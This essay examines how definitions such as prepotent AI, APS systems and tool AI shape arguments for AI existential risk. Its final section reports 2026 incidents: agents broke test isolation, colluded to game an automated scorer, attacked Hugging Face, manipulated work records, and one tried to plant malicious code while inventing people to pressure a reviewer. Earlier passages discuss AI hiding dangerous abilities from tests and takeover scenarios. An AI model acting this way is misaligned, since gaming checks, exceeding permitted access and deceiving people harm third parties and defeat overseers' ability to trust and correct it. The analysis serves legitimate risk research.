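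In the interview he said that he would have preferred the name "unsurvivable", but that some people who read drafts of the report preferred "misaligned". He also accepted that choosing extinction as the threshold was a value judgement. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, pointed out that some futures could be worse than extinction but would not count as misaligned.

This use of "misaligned" differs from the ordinary one, which concerns unintended aims. If a terrorist group deploys a prepotent AI to kill everyone and it succeeds, it is misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), even though it did what its users intended. If an AI instead keeps humanity alive in permanent captivity against its developers' wishes, it is misaligned in the ordinary sense but is not MPAI. Someone who uses both senses could therefore move from "many AI systems will have unintended aims" to "many prepotent systems will be unsurvivable"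 without giving a reason for the second claim.

MPAI also excludes some extinctions. Critch and Krueger mention AI that leads to human extinction even though people could have prevented the extinction at every point. They place this case between prepotent AI and MPAI, but that is right only if people could have saved themselves without stopping the transformation, for example by moving into shelters. If people could have switched the AI off at any time, it was not prepotent. People have often failed to use powers they had, so this is a significant omission for anyone who wants the term to cover every route to extinction.

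### The human-fragility argument

Critch and Krueger have an argument that prepotent AI would probably be unsurvivable unless people took care to make it safe. It has four steps:

1. People can survive only within narrow limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and suitable temperature, pressure and radiation, without too many poisons in the air or water. Machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars.
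2. Prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth on a global scale, and nobody could stop or reverse the change.
3. Breaching just one of the limits would be enough to cause extinction. Changes that seem harmless at first might eventually breach one as they build up.
4. Most possible future states of the Earth are therefore unsurvivable, and deploying prepotent AI with no effort to make it safe would probably lead to one of them.

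The third step relies on there being many limits, so that some breach can be likely even if each particular one is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 limits and that prepotent AI has a 5% chance of breaching each. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one breach is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If each of the 20 limits had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 18%. But the failures might not be independent. If developers had managed to build a system that kept the air breathable, it would probably keep the water drinkable too. If all 20 limits always held or failed together, the chance that at least one would fail would be no higher than the chance for a single limit.

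The second step matters because it leaves people unable to correct problems. Critch compares the state of the Earth to a set of knobs. People don't set them perfectly, but they can gradually turn one back when it starts to go wrong. Once they lose control of the knobs, even a slow drift could be fatal.

However, the second step does not show that the change would be physical. An AI could permanently take over the world's governments without altering the atmosphere, and such a takeover would surely be as significant as the industrial revolution. The argument works better for self-replicating machines or an expanding robot industry, which would use up resources and produce waste heat and pollution.

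The size of the change is not enough either. The first clause sets humanity's own transformation of the Earth as the standard, and the human population grew enormously during that transformation. Critch and Krueger would reply that human activity has already shown that it could destroy our species as a side effect, and that AI could make a wider variety of changes more quickly.

### Is an AI system like a random planet?

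Critch and Krueger support the fourth step by comparing an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet. They expect that both would most likely be unsurvivable.

One difference is that the Earth is already habitable, so an AI would have to make it uninhabitable, whereas a random planet was probably never close to suitable for people. Another is that nobody chooses an AI system at random. Developers discard systems that do badly in tests, customers refuse products that don't do what they want, and hardly any developers or customers want to die.

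Critch expects commercial pressure to solve much of the problem of making one AI do what one person or institution wants, because a company can't sell a powerful system that nobody can direct. But a product can give its users what they want while harming everyone else, as petrol cars do. He expects harms that nobody in particular is responsible for, such as those from many interacting systems, to remain neglected. Commercial pressure would also stop working once a prepotent system was in use, because dissatisfied customers could not get rid of it.

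How much protection selection offers depends on how common survivable designs are and how well developers can recognise them. Suppose that one prepotent design in 1,000 is survivable, and that developers' tests accept 90% of the survivable designs but also 1% of the unsurvivable ones. The share of accepted designs that are survivable is then:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

If half of the designs were survivable to begin with, the same tests would raise the share to about 99%. Conditions on other planets are not evidence about the designs that developers would consider, so the comparison with planets gives little reason to prefer the first case to this one, even though it encourages readers to assume something like the first.

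Critch and Krueger largely accept this in a qualification. They write that the danger depends on the distribution the AI comes from, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into coordinated safety work. They say it might be enough to avoid the danger if the whole AI research community became deeply engaged in preserving human existence, but they leave open whether less care would be enough.

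Critch and Krueger mention research on accidents that points in both directions. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that we should expect catastrophic failures in complex systems with tightly linked parts. Studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Prepotent AI would have to remain safe for much longer than that, and they ask why people would take the risk instead of building beneficial AI that is not prepotent.

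Critch was less cautious in the interview. He said that almost any prepotent AI that people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, though he allowed that he might be the one who was confused and that making it safe might be easy. The written argument supports a weaker claim, that there is good reason not to deploy prepotent AI carelessly. It includes no estimate of how often careful developers would fail.

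### Does the definition assume its conclusion?

The premise about control is true of prepotent AI by definition, because AI that people could stop would not be prepotent. Doubts about that premise therefore become doubts about whether prepotent AI will arrive, just as doubts about adoption become doubts about arrival under the actual-effect reading. Suppose there is a 40% chance that developers build AI capable of transforming the world, and a 25% chance that people could not stop it once someone deployed it. Critics of an argument about transformative AI can ask for evidence for the 25%, but in an argument about prepotent AI that figure is already multiplied into a 10% chance of arrival.

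The definition of MPAI also makes the premise about harm true by definition. "MPAI would cause human extinction" is true in the same way as "a lethal dose would kill you", and neither statement gives any reason to expect that the AI or the dose will be made. A writer who shows in detail how terrible MPAI would be and then treats the risk as established is making a circular argument.

Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI is probably physically possible, which is a much weaker claim than that someone will build and deploy it. They don't confuse the two, but a hurried reader easily could. CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), an announcement from the research centre where Critch worked, describes prepotence as sufficient to pose a "substantial (arguably inevitable) existential threat". This means the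 threat is arguably inevitable if prepotent AI exists, and the announcement offers no argument that it will. Its claim that prepotence is more likely to come before superintelligence is about their order, not whether either will arrive.

The premise about control also leaves open whether people could direct a transformation that they could not stop, as the table shows. For instance, they might persuade an unstoppable robot industry to move its most polluting factories to the Moon. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that people could neither stop nor direct the system.

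The definition doesn't support the premise about aims, because a system could become prepotent by replicating, without having any goals. It may even make the premise about use harder to defend, because a developer who knew a system was prepotent would have a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory.

### Prepotence that nobody recognises

Critch and Krueger consider several reasons why someone might deploy MPAI anyway, including malice, indifference to human survival, and a race in which competitors neglect safety. But developers may deploy it without any such motive if they don't realise that their system is or could become prepotent.

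Developers might unknowingly deploy a system that is already prepotent because they never assessed it or assessed it wrongly. They might also deploy one that becomes prepotent later, when they are no longer paying enough attention to how people use it or what it has learned. Critch thinks much of the risk comes from people who make technology without realising how large its impact will be.

Unrecognised prepotence makes extinction more likely because it undermines safety work. For example, a company might design its safeguards for a tool that a few factories will use, assuming that engineers can shut it down if it fails. If nobody can shut it down, the company will have no safeguards designed for that situation.

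A system's behaviour might also hide what it can do. If developers discard every version that shows a dangerous ability, the versions that remain will include some whose dangerous abilities the tests missed. While pursuing the objective its developers gave it, a system that can plan and reason about people might learn to get around measures meant to keep prepotent systems out of use. Critch and Krueger say that one could call this deception, but that the danger does not depend on whether the system intends anything.

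"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" calls for a rigorous scientific theory for recognising prepotence. An experiment could not easily replace such a theory, because the only direct way to show that people cannot stop a system is for them to try and fail. If they do stop it, they learn that the system was not prepotent then, but it might become so after an upgrade or once more people depend on it.

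Developers could instead look for abilities that might lead to prepotence, such as manipulating people or self-replication. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms, groups prepotent AI with other terms for AI that has extremely hazardous capabilities, rather than with terms for AI's effects on society. It argues that such definitions focus attention on the most important points of no return, but warns that people may not be able to list every dangerous ability in advance. Prepotence also depends on people's defences, so even a complete list of abilities would not fully settle whether an AI is prepotent.

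### Could prepotent AI be benign?

The two clauses don't require prepotent AI to be harmful. Critch imagines an unstoppable system that builds infrastructure all over the world to look after people's health and education. It might take care of everyone forever, so that humanity never went extinct. Such a system would be prepotent but not MPAI.

Critch says he knows many people who want to build a prepotent AI as a protector, because they fear that humanity will otherwise destroy itself. He thinks their reasoning makes sense but the plan is far too dangerous, because they would have no second chance if they made a mistake. At present, if half of humanity died in a disaster, the other half would probably notice and do something about the cause. A single unstoppable system would remove that chance to respond. He concludes that people should never make prepotent AI.

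This conclusion depends on comparing the risk of building a protector with the risk of going without one, and he gives no figure for either. If humanity were very likely to destroy itself without a protector, even a dangerous attempt to build one might be worthwhile. If people can manage the other threats with AI they can switch off, as Critch hopes, the attempt would add a large risk for little benefit.

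Even a protector that works perfectly is open to a moral objection. When Perry suggested that prepotence might be incompatible with alignment, Critch agreed that this was possible, because people might eventually decide that a system they can't stop is wrong in itself. Similarly, according to the blog post about terminology, building prepotent AI would by definition mean losing control, even if nobody died. In Carlsmith's argument, the permanent disempowerment of humanity is itself the catastrophe. A well-meaning, unstoppable system could therefore count as aligned by Critch and Krueger's standard and still be a disaster by Carlsmith's.

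## Can one argument move between these definitions?

Most of the evidence that advanced AI is coming concerns systems that do useful work, while the most alarming predictions concern systems that nobody could stop. It is easy to join the two in one argument without noticing that the subject has changed:

- By 2035, AI will be able to do most remote work.
- People couldn't stop AI that powerful, and it might well kill everyone.
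- So by 2035 there will be AI that might well kill everyone.

The words "AI that powerful" make the change of definition easy to miss. The prediction about 2035 is about systems that can keep accounts and answer customers, but the claim that people couldn't stop them is about something like prepotent AI, so both could be true and the conclusion still false. The same thing happens when someone uses Chen and colleagues' definition of "AGI" to show that it has arrived and OpenAI's definition to show what it can do. One way to check for this is to replace the term, and any phrase such as "these systems" that stands in for it, with the full definition.

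### What the change does to the numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance of remote-work AI by some date, and that prepotent AI, once built, carries a 30% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 24%. But the 30% applies only if someone builds prepotent AI, and the 80% is not the probability of that. The calculation needs another factor:

P(catastrophe by this path) = P(remote-work AI) × P(prepotent AI | remote-work AI) × P(catastrophe | both)

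If prepotent AI follows in only a quarter of the futures with remote-work AI, the result is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 6%.

The answer of 24% would be right if remote-work AI always led to prepotent AI. Someone might believe this because AI that can do most computer work could also do most AI research, and the resulting feedback loop might be very strong. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how research responds to extra effort and how soon computing power runs short, and the definition of remote-work AI doesn't settle either question.

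The 6% figure omits other paths to catastrophe, each of which needs its own evidence. If futures with remote-work AI but no prepotent AI have a 2% chance of catastrophe, that adds 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.02, or 1.2%. Prepotent AI might also arrive without remote-work AI, perhaps as a self-replicating system with narrow abilities. If this happened in 5% of the futures without remote-work AI, with the same 30% chance of catastrophe, it would add another 0.3%, for a total of 7.5%.

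### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument for existential risk from AI of a similar change of subject. They reconstruct it from two premises:

- The singularity claim: people may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
- The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

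The singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are the premises of an argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the kind people have, at a much higher level. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If Müller and Cannon are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

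They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They think the orthogonality thesis becomes implausible if both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, so a system that far exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the difficulty is with the singularity claim. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a much improved version would need thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of that thought could not also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

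Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Knowing about electricity, money and people is useful for almost any goal, so a system could learn about all of them just to win at Go. It could also reflect on its goal, but it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would consider whether switching to ecosystem preservation would lead to more paperclips. Switching usually wouldn't, though Häggström imagines a case where a more powerful AI bribes it to switch by promising a huge number of paperclips.

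He also distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and concluding it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone would have negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the claim is false, and the system would reject it *because* it is intelligent. Häggström acknowledges that defining "utility" this way may seem to assume, without justification, that values are subjective. He leaves unsettled some questions about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants.

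This answers the charge of ambiguity well, but it relies on examples in which the AI has a single fixed goal from the start. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. Whether AI systems will be more single-minded than people depends on how developers build them.

The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim that any goal is possible. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith points out that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. Someone who uses the thesis to conclude that AI will *probably* have dangerous goals has therefore shifted again, from what is possible to what is likely. The premise about goals needs separate evidence even if the meaning of "intelligence" is clear.

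Müller and Cannon accept that they may have made a mistake or overlooked a better argument. They also accept that AI with great instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Which definitions entail which

Impact-based definitions avoid the word "intelligence", but a writer can still slip from one of them to another. One definition entails another if nothing could meet it without also meeting the other. Few of the definitions in use are related in this way:

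- Prepotent AI is transformative by definition, and misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) is prepotent by definition.
- Remote-work AI is transformative only if firms use it widely and a shortage of physical work doesn't hold back the economy too much.
- PASTA is transformative only if someone runs it on a large scale and the extra research effort isn't cancelled out by new ideas becoming harder to find.
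- PASTA and remote-work AI don't entail each other. An AI remote worker can't prepare tissue samples, and an AI scientist might be useless at most other jobs.
- Transformative AI, PASTA and remote-work AI do not entail prepotence. For example, a PASTA system might only match human scientists and run on computers that its owners can switch off.

All prepotent AI is transformative, so transformative AI must be at least as likely to arrive as prepotent AI, provided that both terms refer to what would happen on deployment. If the chance of transformative AI is 40%, the chance of prepotent AI is at most 40% and could be close to zero. But an estimate that prepotent AI has a 30% chance of causing catastrophe can't be applied to transformative AI in general, which also includes systems that people could stop.

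The table shows how much each definition supports the five premises. "Open" means the premise needs an argument from outside the definition, and "easier" means the definition gives some support. The arrival column lists the doubts someone must overcome to show that the AI will exist.

| Term | Arrival | Use | Aims | Control | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | size of the change | true by definition on the actual-effect reading, otherwise easier | open | open | open |
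| PASTA | laboratory work | easier | open | easier if the feedback loop is strong | easier |
| Remote-work AI | range of jobs, cost | easier | open | open | open |
| APS systems | planning, strategic awareness | open | open | easier | open |
| Prepotent AI | size of the change, failure of control | open, perhaps harder | open | true by definition | easier |
| MPAI | size of the change, failure of control, extinction | open, perhaps harder | open | true by definition | true by definition |

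None of the definitions establishes the premise about aims. Carlsmith's APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware) come closest, because they have the abilities needed to seek power deliberately. But Carlsmith remarks in a discussion with a reviewer that a perfect butler also makes plans and understands the world well enough to count as strategically aware.

### Carlsmith's bridging premises

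A bridging premise connects the systems people expect to exist with the more dangerous situation they fear. For example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* states its bridging premises and gives each a probability.

Carlsmith's APS systems must have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with advanced capability can almost fully automate tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, and it may consist of many smaller systems. A system with strategic awareness can predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses that prediction in its plans.

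AlphaGo makes plans, but it isn't strategically aware because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith thinks the same is probably true of self-driving cars, whose models are also too narrow.

He considered using "transformative AI" instead. AI that took power from everyone would certainly be transformative, but he calls this "the result, not the cause", and the result is what he is trying to forecast. He also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He prefers to set the threshold too low, so some APS systems might not be very threatening, and he warns readers to remember this when they assign probabilities to the later premises. A reader who forgot this would repeat the mistake in the argument about remote work.

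His six premises concern what happens by 2070. The probability of each assumes that all the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
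4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage: 65%.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Premises 2 to 5 connect APS systems to human disempowerment, and together they have a probability of about 8%. Without them, Carlsmith would have multiplied the 65% for APS systems by the 95% for disempowerment being bad, and got 62% instead of 5%.

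The fifth premise moves the argument from systems that do great damage to something close to prepotence. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion in damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but very far from the end of human control. People could respond by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing to ban some systems. They might still fail, particularly if AI improved too quickly for them to learn from their mistakes, or if careful developers fell behind careless ones. An argument about prepotent AI would include this failure in the definition of the AI, whereas Carlsmith gives it a 40% probability, which readers can dispute.

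The third premise also sets a lower bar for success than a claim that alignment is very hard, because an AI system need only behave well in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith expects full alignment, which covers every possible situation, to be very difficult, but he is much less sure that meeting the lower bar would be. He gives the premise a probability of only 40% because he thinks ordinary tests would reveal many of the problems unless the system was deceiving its developers.

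Carlsmith supports his first premise with forecasts about AI defined in other ways. He cites Cotra's estimate of a more than 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and forecasts from the website Metaculus about AGI. He also cites a survey in which experts gave a chance of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the question, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. These forecasts could be too high for APS systems, because transformative AI need not plan, or too low, because an APS system only has to excel at some tasks. Carlsmith treats them as background for a personal estimate and invites readers to substitute their own.

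He doesn't have much confidence in the final figure either. When he tried pessimistic and optimistic values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would also add a percentage point or two for disasters caused by power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022, he raised the total to more than 10%.

### What the reviewers disputed

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked several people to review a draft, and their estimates varied widely. At the high end, Nate Soares gave about 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. At the low end, David Thorstad's answers implied 0.00002%, according to a commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

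One objection is that using many premises can make the final estimate too low. People tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, so each extra premise lowers the product, even if that premise is almost certainly true. They may also set the later probabilities too low because they fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises had all come true. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the format had lowered his estimate.

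This is a difficulty for anyone who wants arguments to state their bridging premises. In the example about remote work, adding one premise reduced the risk from 24% to 6%. If the correct probability for that premise was 80% and people wrote 25% out of caution, the longer calculation would be less accurate than the short one. But Carlsmith points out that fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. His own three-premise version still comes to about 5%.

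It also helps to estimate the conclusion directly, and to look for the reason if the two answers differ. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters to make this comparison when they reviewed Carlsmith's report.

Soares objected to the multi-stage format too. Using the three-premise version, he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, where Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%. He said some of the apparent disagreement might arise because he was using his own concept of AI worth worrying about. His concept covers systems that can reason long and deeply enough to reach extremely dangerous technologies, such as tiny machines that could spread to every person on Earth and kill them all at once.

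Soares's concept is broader than Carlsmith's in that it doesn't require strategic awareness and uses a looser idea of planning. But Soares requires the systems to be more capable, which should make their arrival less likely and the later premises more likely. He still gives their arrival a higher probability than Carlsmith does, 85% compared with 65%, so they must also disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

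Soares's concept also refers to something more like an alien mind than an extension of a human's will. Carlsmith objected to putting this in the definition because he wanted to leave open whether such systems would be aligned. If the definition already includes part of the premise about aims, a high probability for that premise is less informative than it looks.

Carlsmith and Soares also discussed a bridging premise. Carlsmith asked how optimistic Soares would be if there were a larger gap between AGI or transformative AI and AI that could build deadly nanotechnology. Soares considers the gap small because he thinks the main obstacle to such technology is thinking, and that better thinking can produce sudden jumps in ability. For example, someone who has worked out 90% of a design for nanomachines does not get machines with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that many technologies have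 improved gradually even though they had to pass a threshold. Aeroplanes in 1903 could fly only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. If Soares is right, the step from AGI to something like prepotent AI is small, but he has to defend that view with engineering claims that others can challenge.

Even the word "planning" in Carlsmith's definition can change meaning. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel compared AlphaGo with and without the search procedure that simulates possible moves. The search lets AlphaGo improve a decision by thinking for longer. Without it, the network just produces a move, which Garfinkel would not call planning in the strict sense. Kokotajlo replied that a large enough network might learn to run something like simulations internally. Both versions might count as planners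 on a looser definition, but Garfinkel said he would then no longer understand what the distinction was or why it mattered.

The choice of definition affects Carlsmith's argument because he expects planners to seek power only if they use their understanding of the world to choose actions that further their objectives. Someone might count a network as a planner merely because it plays Go well, then conclude that the network has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Only the stricter definition supports that conclusion, although the looser one makes it easy to show that planners exist.

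## If tools directed by people transform the world, is there still a misalignment argument?

Electricity transformed the world without having aims of its own. People chose where to build power stations and what to plug in, and the resulting harm came from their decisions and mistakes. Transformative AI could work the same way. So could PASTA, which might be a collection of research tools, and remote-work AI, which might finish each job and wait for the next. The premise that the AI has aims of its own would then be false, however large the transformation.

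People can direct a tool in two ways. A person may approve each action before it happens, as a driver does with a suggested route, or may set a task and let the system choose its own actions, as a client does with a contractor. The case against misalignment risk is much stronger for the first.

### AI that advises or explains

In 2012, Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI for assuming that AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to follow or ignore it. He described two kinds of program that start with the same calculation:

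- A tool works out which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the data it has. It then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
- An agent works out the same thing and carries out the action.

Karnofsky thought that programmers could build a tool rather than an agent whenever the calculation was separate from acting on its result, as it was in nearly all the software he knew. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to achieve anything. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why.

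Gwern criticizes this idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* but gives a good example of how such a tool would do research. Developers train an AI on chemical structures labelled by whether they turned out to be useful drugs. It then classifies new structures, and doctors decide which ones to test on patients.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea from single programs to the whole economy. In his "comprehensive AI services", many systems each do a limited task, and together they can do anything a general agent could. A translation service might contain more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Developing new services is also a service, so AI research could speed itself up without any system rewriting itself. Shah, in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, says the core of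 the model is its focus on how people will develop general intelligence.

Drexler applies the model to medical research. Some systems would simulate biology or run experiments, and others would compare proposals and manage projects. People would still decide on funding, experiments with living subjects and treatment, partly because the law requires it. He contrasts this with a thought experiment about a single superintelligent agent told to cure cancer, which might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler sees no compelling reason to build such an agent, since people want the services rather than the agent itself. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would themselves be agents, but their tasks would be bounded.

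*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

These probabilities would be enough to design experiments. Say a crop is equally likely to be failing because of a fungus or a missing mineral. A fungicide has a 90% chance of reviving the plants if the fungus is the cause, and a 10% chance if the missing mineral is. If the plants revive, the probability of the fungus rises from 50% to 90%. Another experiment, whose result has a 55% chance under one explanation and a 45% chance under the other, could raise it only to 55%. A system can work out that the first experiment is more informative without wanting the crop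 to recover.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. The limit would need to be very low for agents that act often. An agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each with a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, would cause about one serious harm a day on average.

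Karnofsky thought agency would be easy to leave out, but Bengio and colleagues expect that it might emerge unintentionally. For example, an AI that forecasts an election could influence the result and so make its forecast come true. They would therefore ask the AI to make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They also propose a training objective that has a single best solution and doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so that more computing power would make the answers more accurate. However, their proposal is a research plan and doesn't establish that such a system could keep up with agents.

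### Why tools might not stay tools

Gwern argues that agents will displace tools because agents are worth more. Drivers want to arrive somewhere, and a list of routes only helps them get there. Human checks also slow the AI down. By Amdahl's law, they take up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster, so removing the person becomes more tempting.

The checking may also become less useful. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people team up with computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mostly chose between moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

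Chess has a clear winner and fixed rules, so people may be easier to replace there than in most fields. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, such as in high-frequency trading and missile defence. But he thinks the pressure is much weaker for long-term strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. A president can spend a week choosing a nuclear strategy that includes responses within minutes. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep their authority.

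This reply is good for rare, important decisions but weaker for the many small ones that add up to a strategy, such as which customers to refuse or which software to install. A person who chooses from a list of options also depends on the person or system that wrote the list.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to try next will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

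Much of the evidence for this relies on a very broad idea of action. One of Gwern's examples is attention, which lets a neural network concentrate on the relevant part of an image or sentence. The network chooses something, but it doesn't send an email or spend any money. Drexler makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training method that Gwern associates with agents. Researchers have used it to train attention mechanisms in vision systems, and the results were not agents. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its "affordances", meaning what it can do in the world. Gwern's examples show that intelligent choices within a computation are valuable, but a developer could allow those choices and still withhold most affordances.

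The argument about imitation also has a gap. Being able to act is an advantage only if the agent learns when not to, as Gwern acknowledges. An owner must also weigh the harm done when the agent acts badly. Gwern lists legal regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that could slow the move to agents.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could become an agent even without competition. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be much better at carrying out plans than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. A person who follows this accurate advice turns the tool into an agent, even if the AI doesn't want anything.

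Developers may also get agents without choosing to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective on hard problems tends to make it more driven. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test. In their 2019 responses to Drexler's report, Shah and Richard Ngo took the services model seriously but were less sure than he was that general agents would offer so little.

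Drexler is less confident about the outcome than some of his section titles suggest. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone prevents it, because many want to and comprehensive services would make it easier. He hopes that by then people will have very capable services for security and advice.

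That hope matters because the premise about aims requires only *some* systems to have unintended goals. If 100 developers each had an independent 1% chance of building a powerful misaligned agent, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even if nearly all AI consisted of tools. But the abundance of tools also makes the premise about control harder to defend, since a rogue agent would face defenders with AI of their own. Anyone arguing for catastrophe in Drexler's world therefore has to explain why those defences would fail.

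### The incidents of July 2026

By 2026 the second arrangement, in which people set a task and a system chooses its own actions, was common. In two incidents that summer, such systems departed from their instructions.

The larger one began with a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days. Many had been given impossible tasks by accident, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

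METR reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. This looks like misalignment in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI wanted the agents to solve each problem by the specified method, and the agents pursued a passing score by methods nobody had approved.

The incident is much weaker evidence of a lasting desire for power. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports that the agents tried to manipulate records of their work but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The worst case he describes is a proposed code change with a misleading description. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's account of the incident suggested that the systems were trying very hard to complete a task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator was useful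 for that. If so, the agents had unintended goals only as steps towards an intended one. Such steps, which here included attacking other people's servers, can still do serious harm.

The incident also bears on two of Drexler's reasons for optimism. He expects training to discourage activity outside the task because it wastes effort. This works only if the score measures what people want. For an agent whose task is impossible, cheating may be the most efficient way to pass. Drexler also thinks that deceptive collusion between AI systems requires unusual and fragile conditions, and he recommends using a variety of independent systems to prevent it. Most of the activity in the attack came from a single unreleased model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent. Greenblatt attributes about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. So the incident shows that many copies of one model can cooperate when they face the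 same obstacle, but it is weaker evidence about a diverse set of services.

The other incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs, against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it. The reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

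| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages don't show how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

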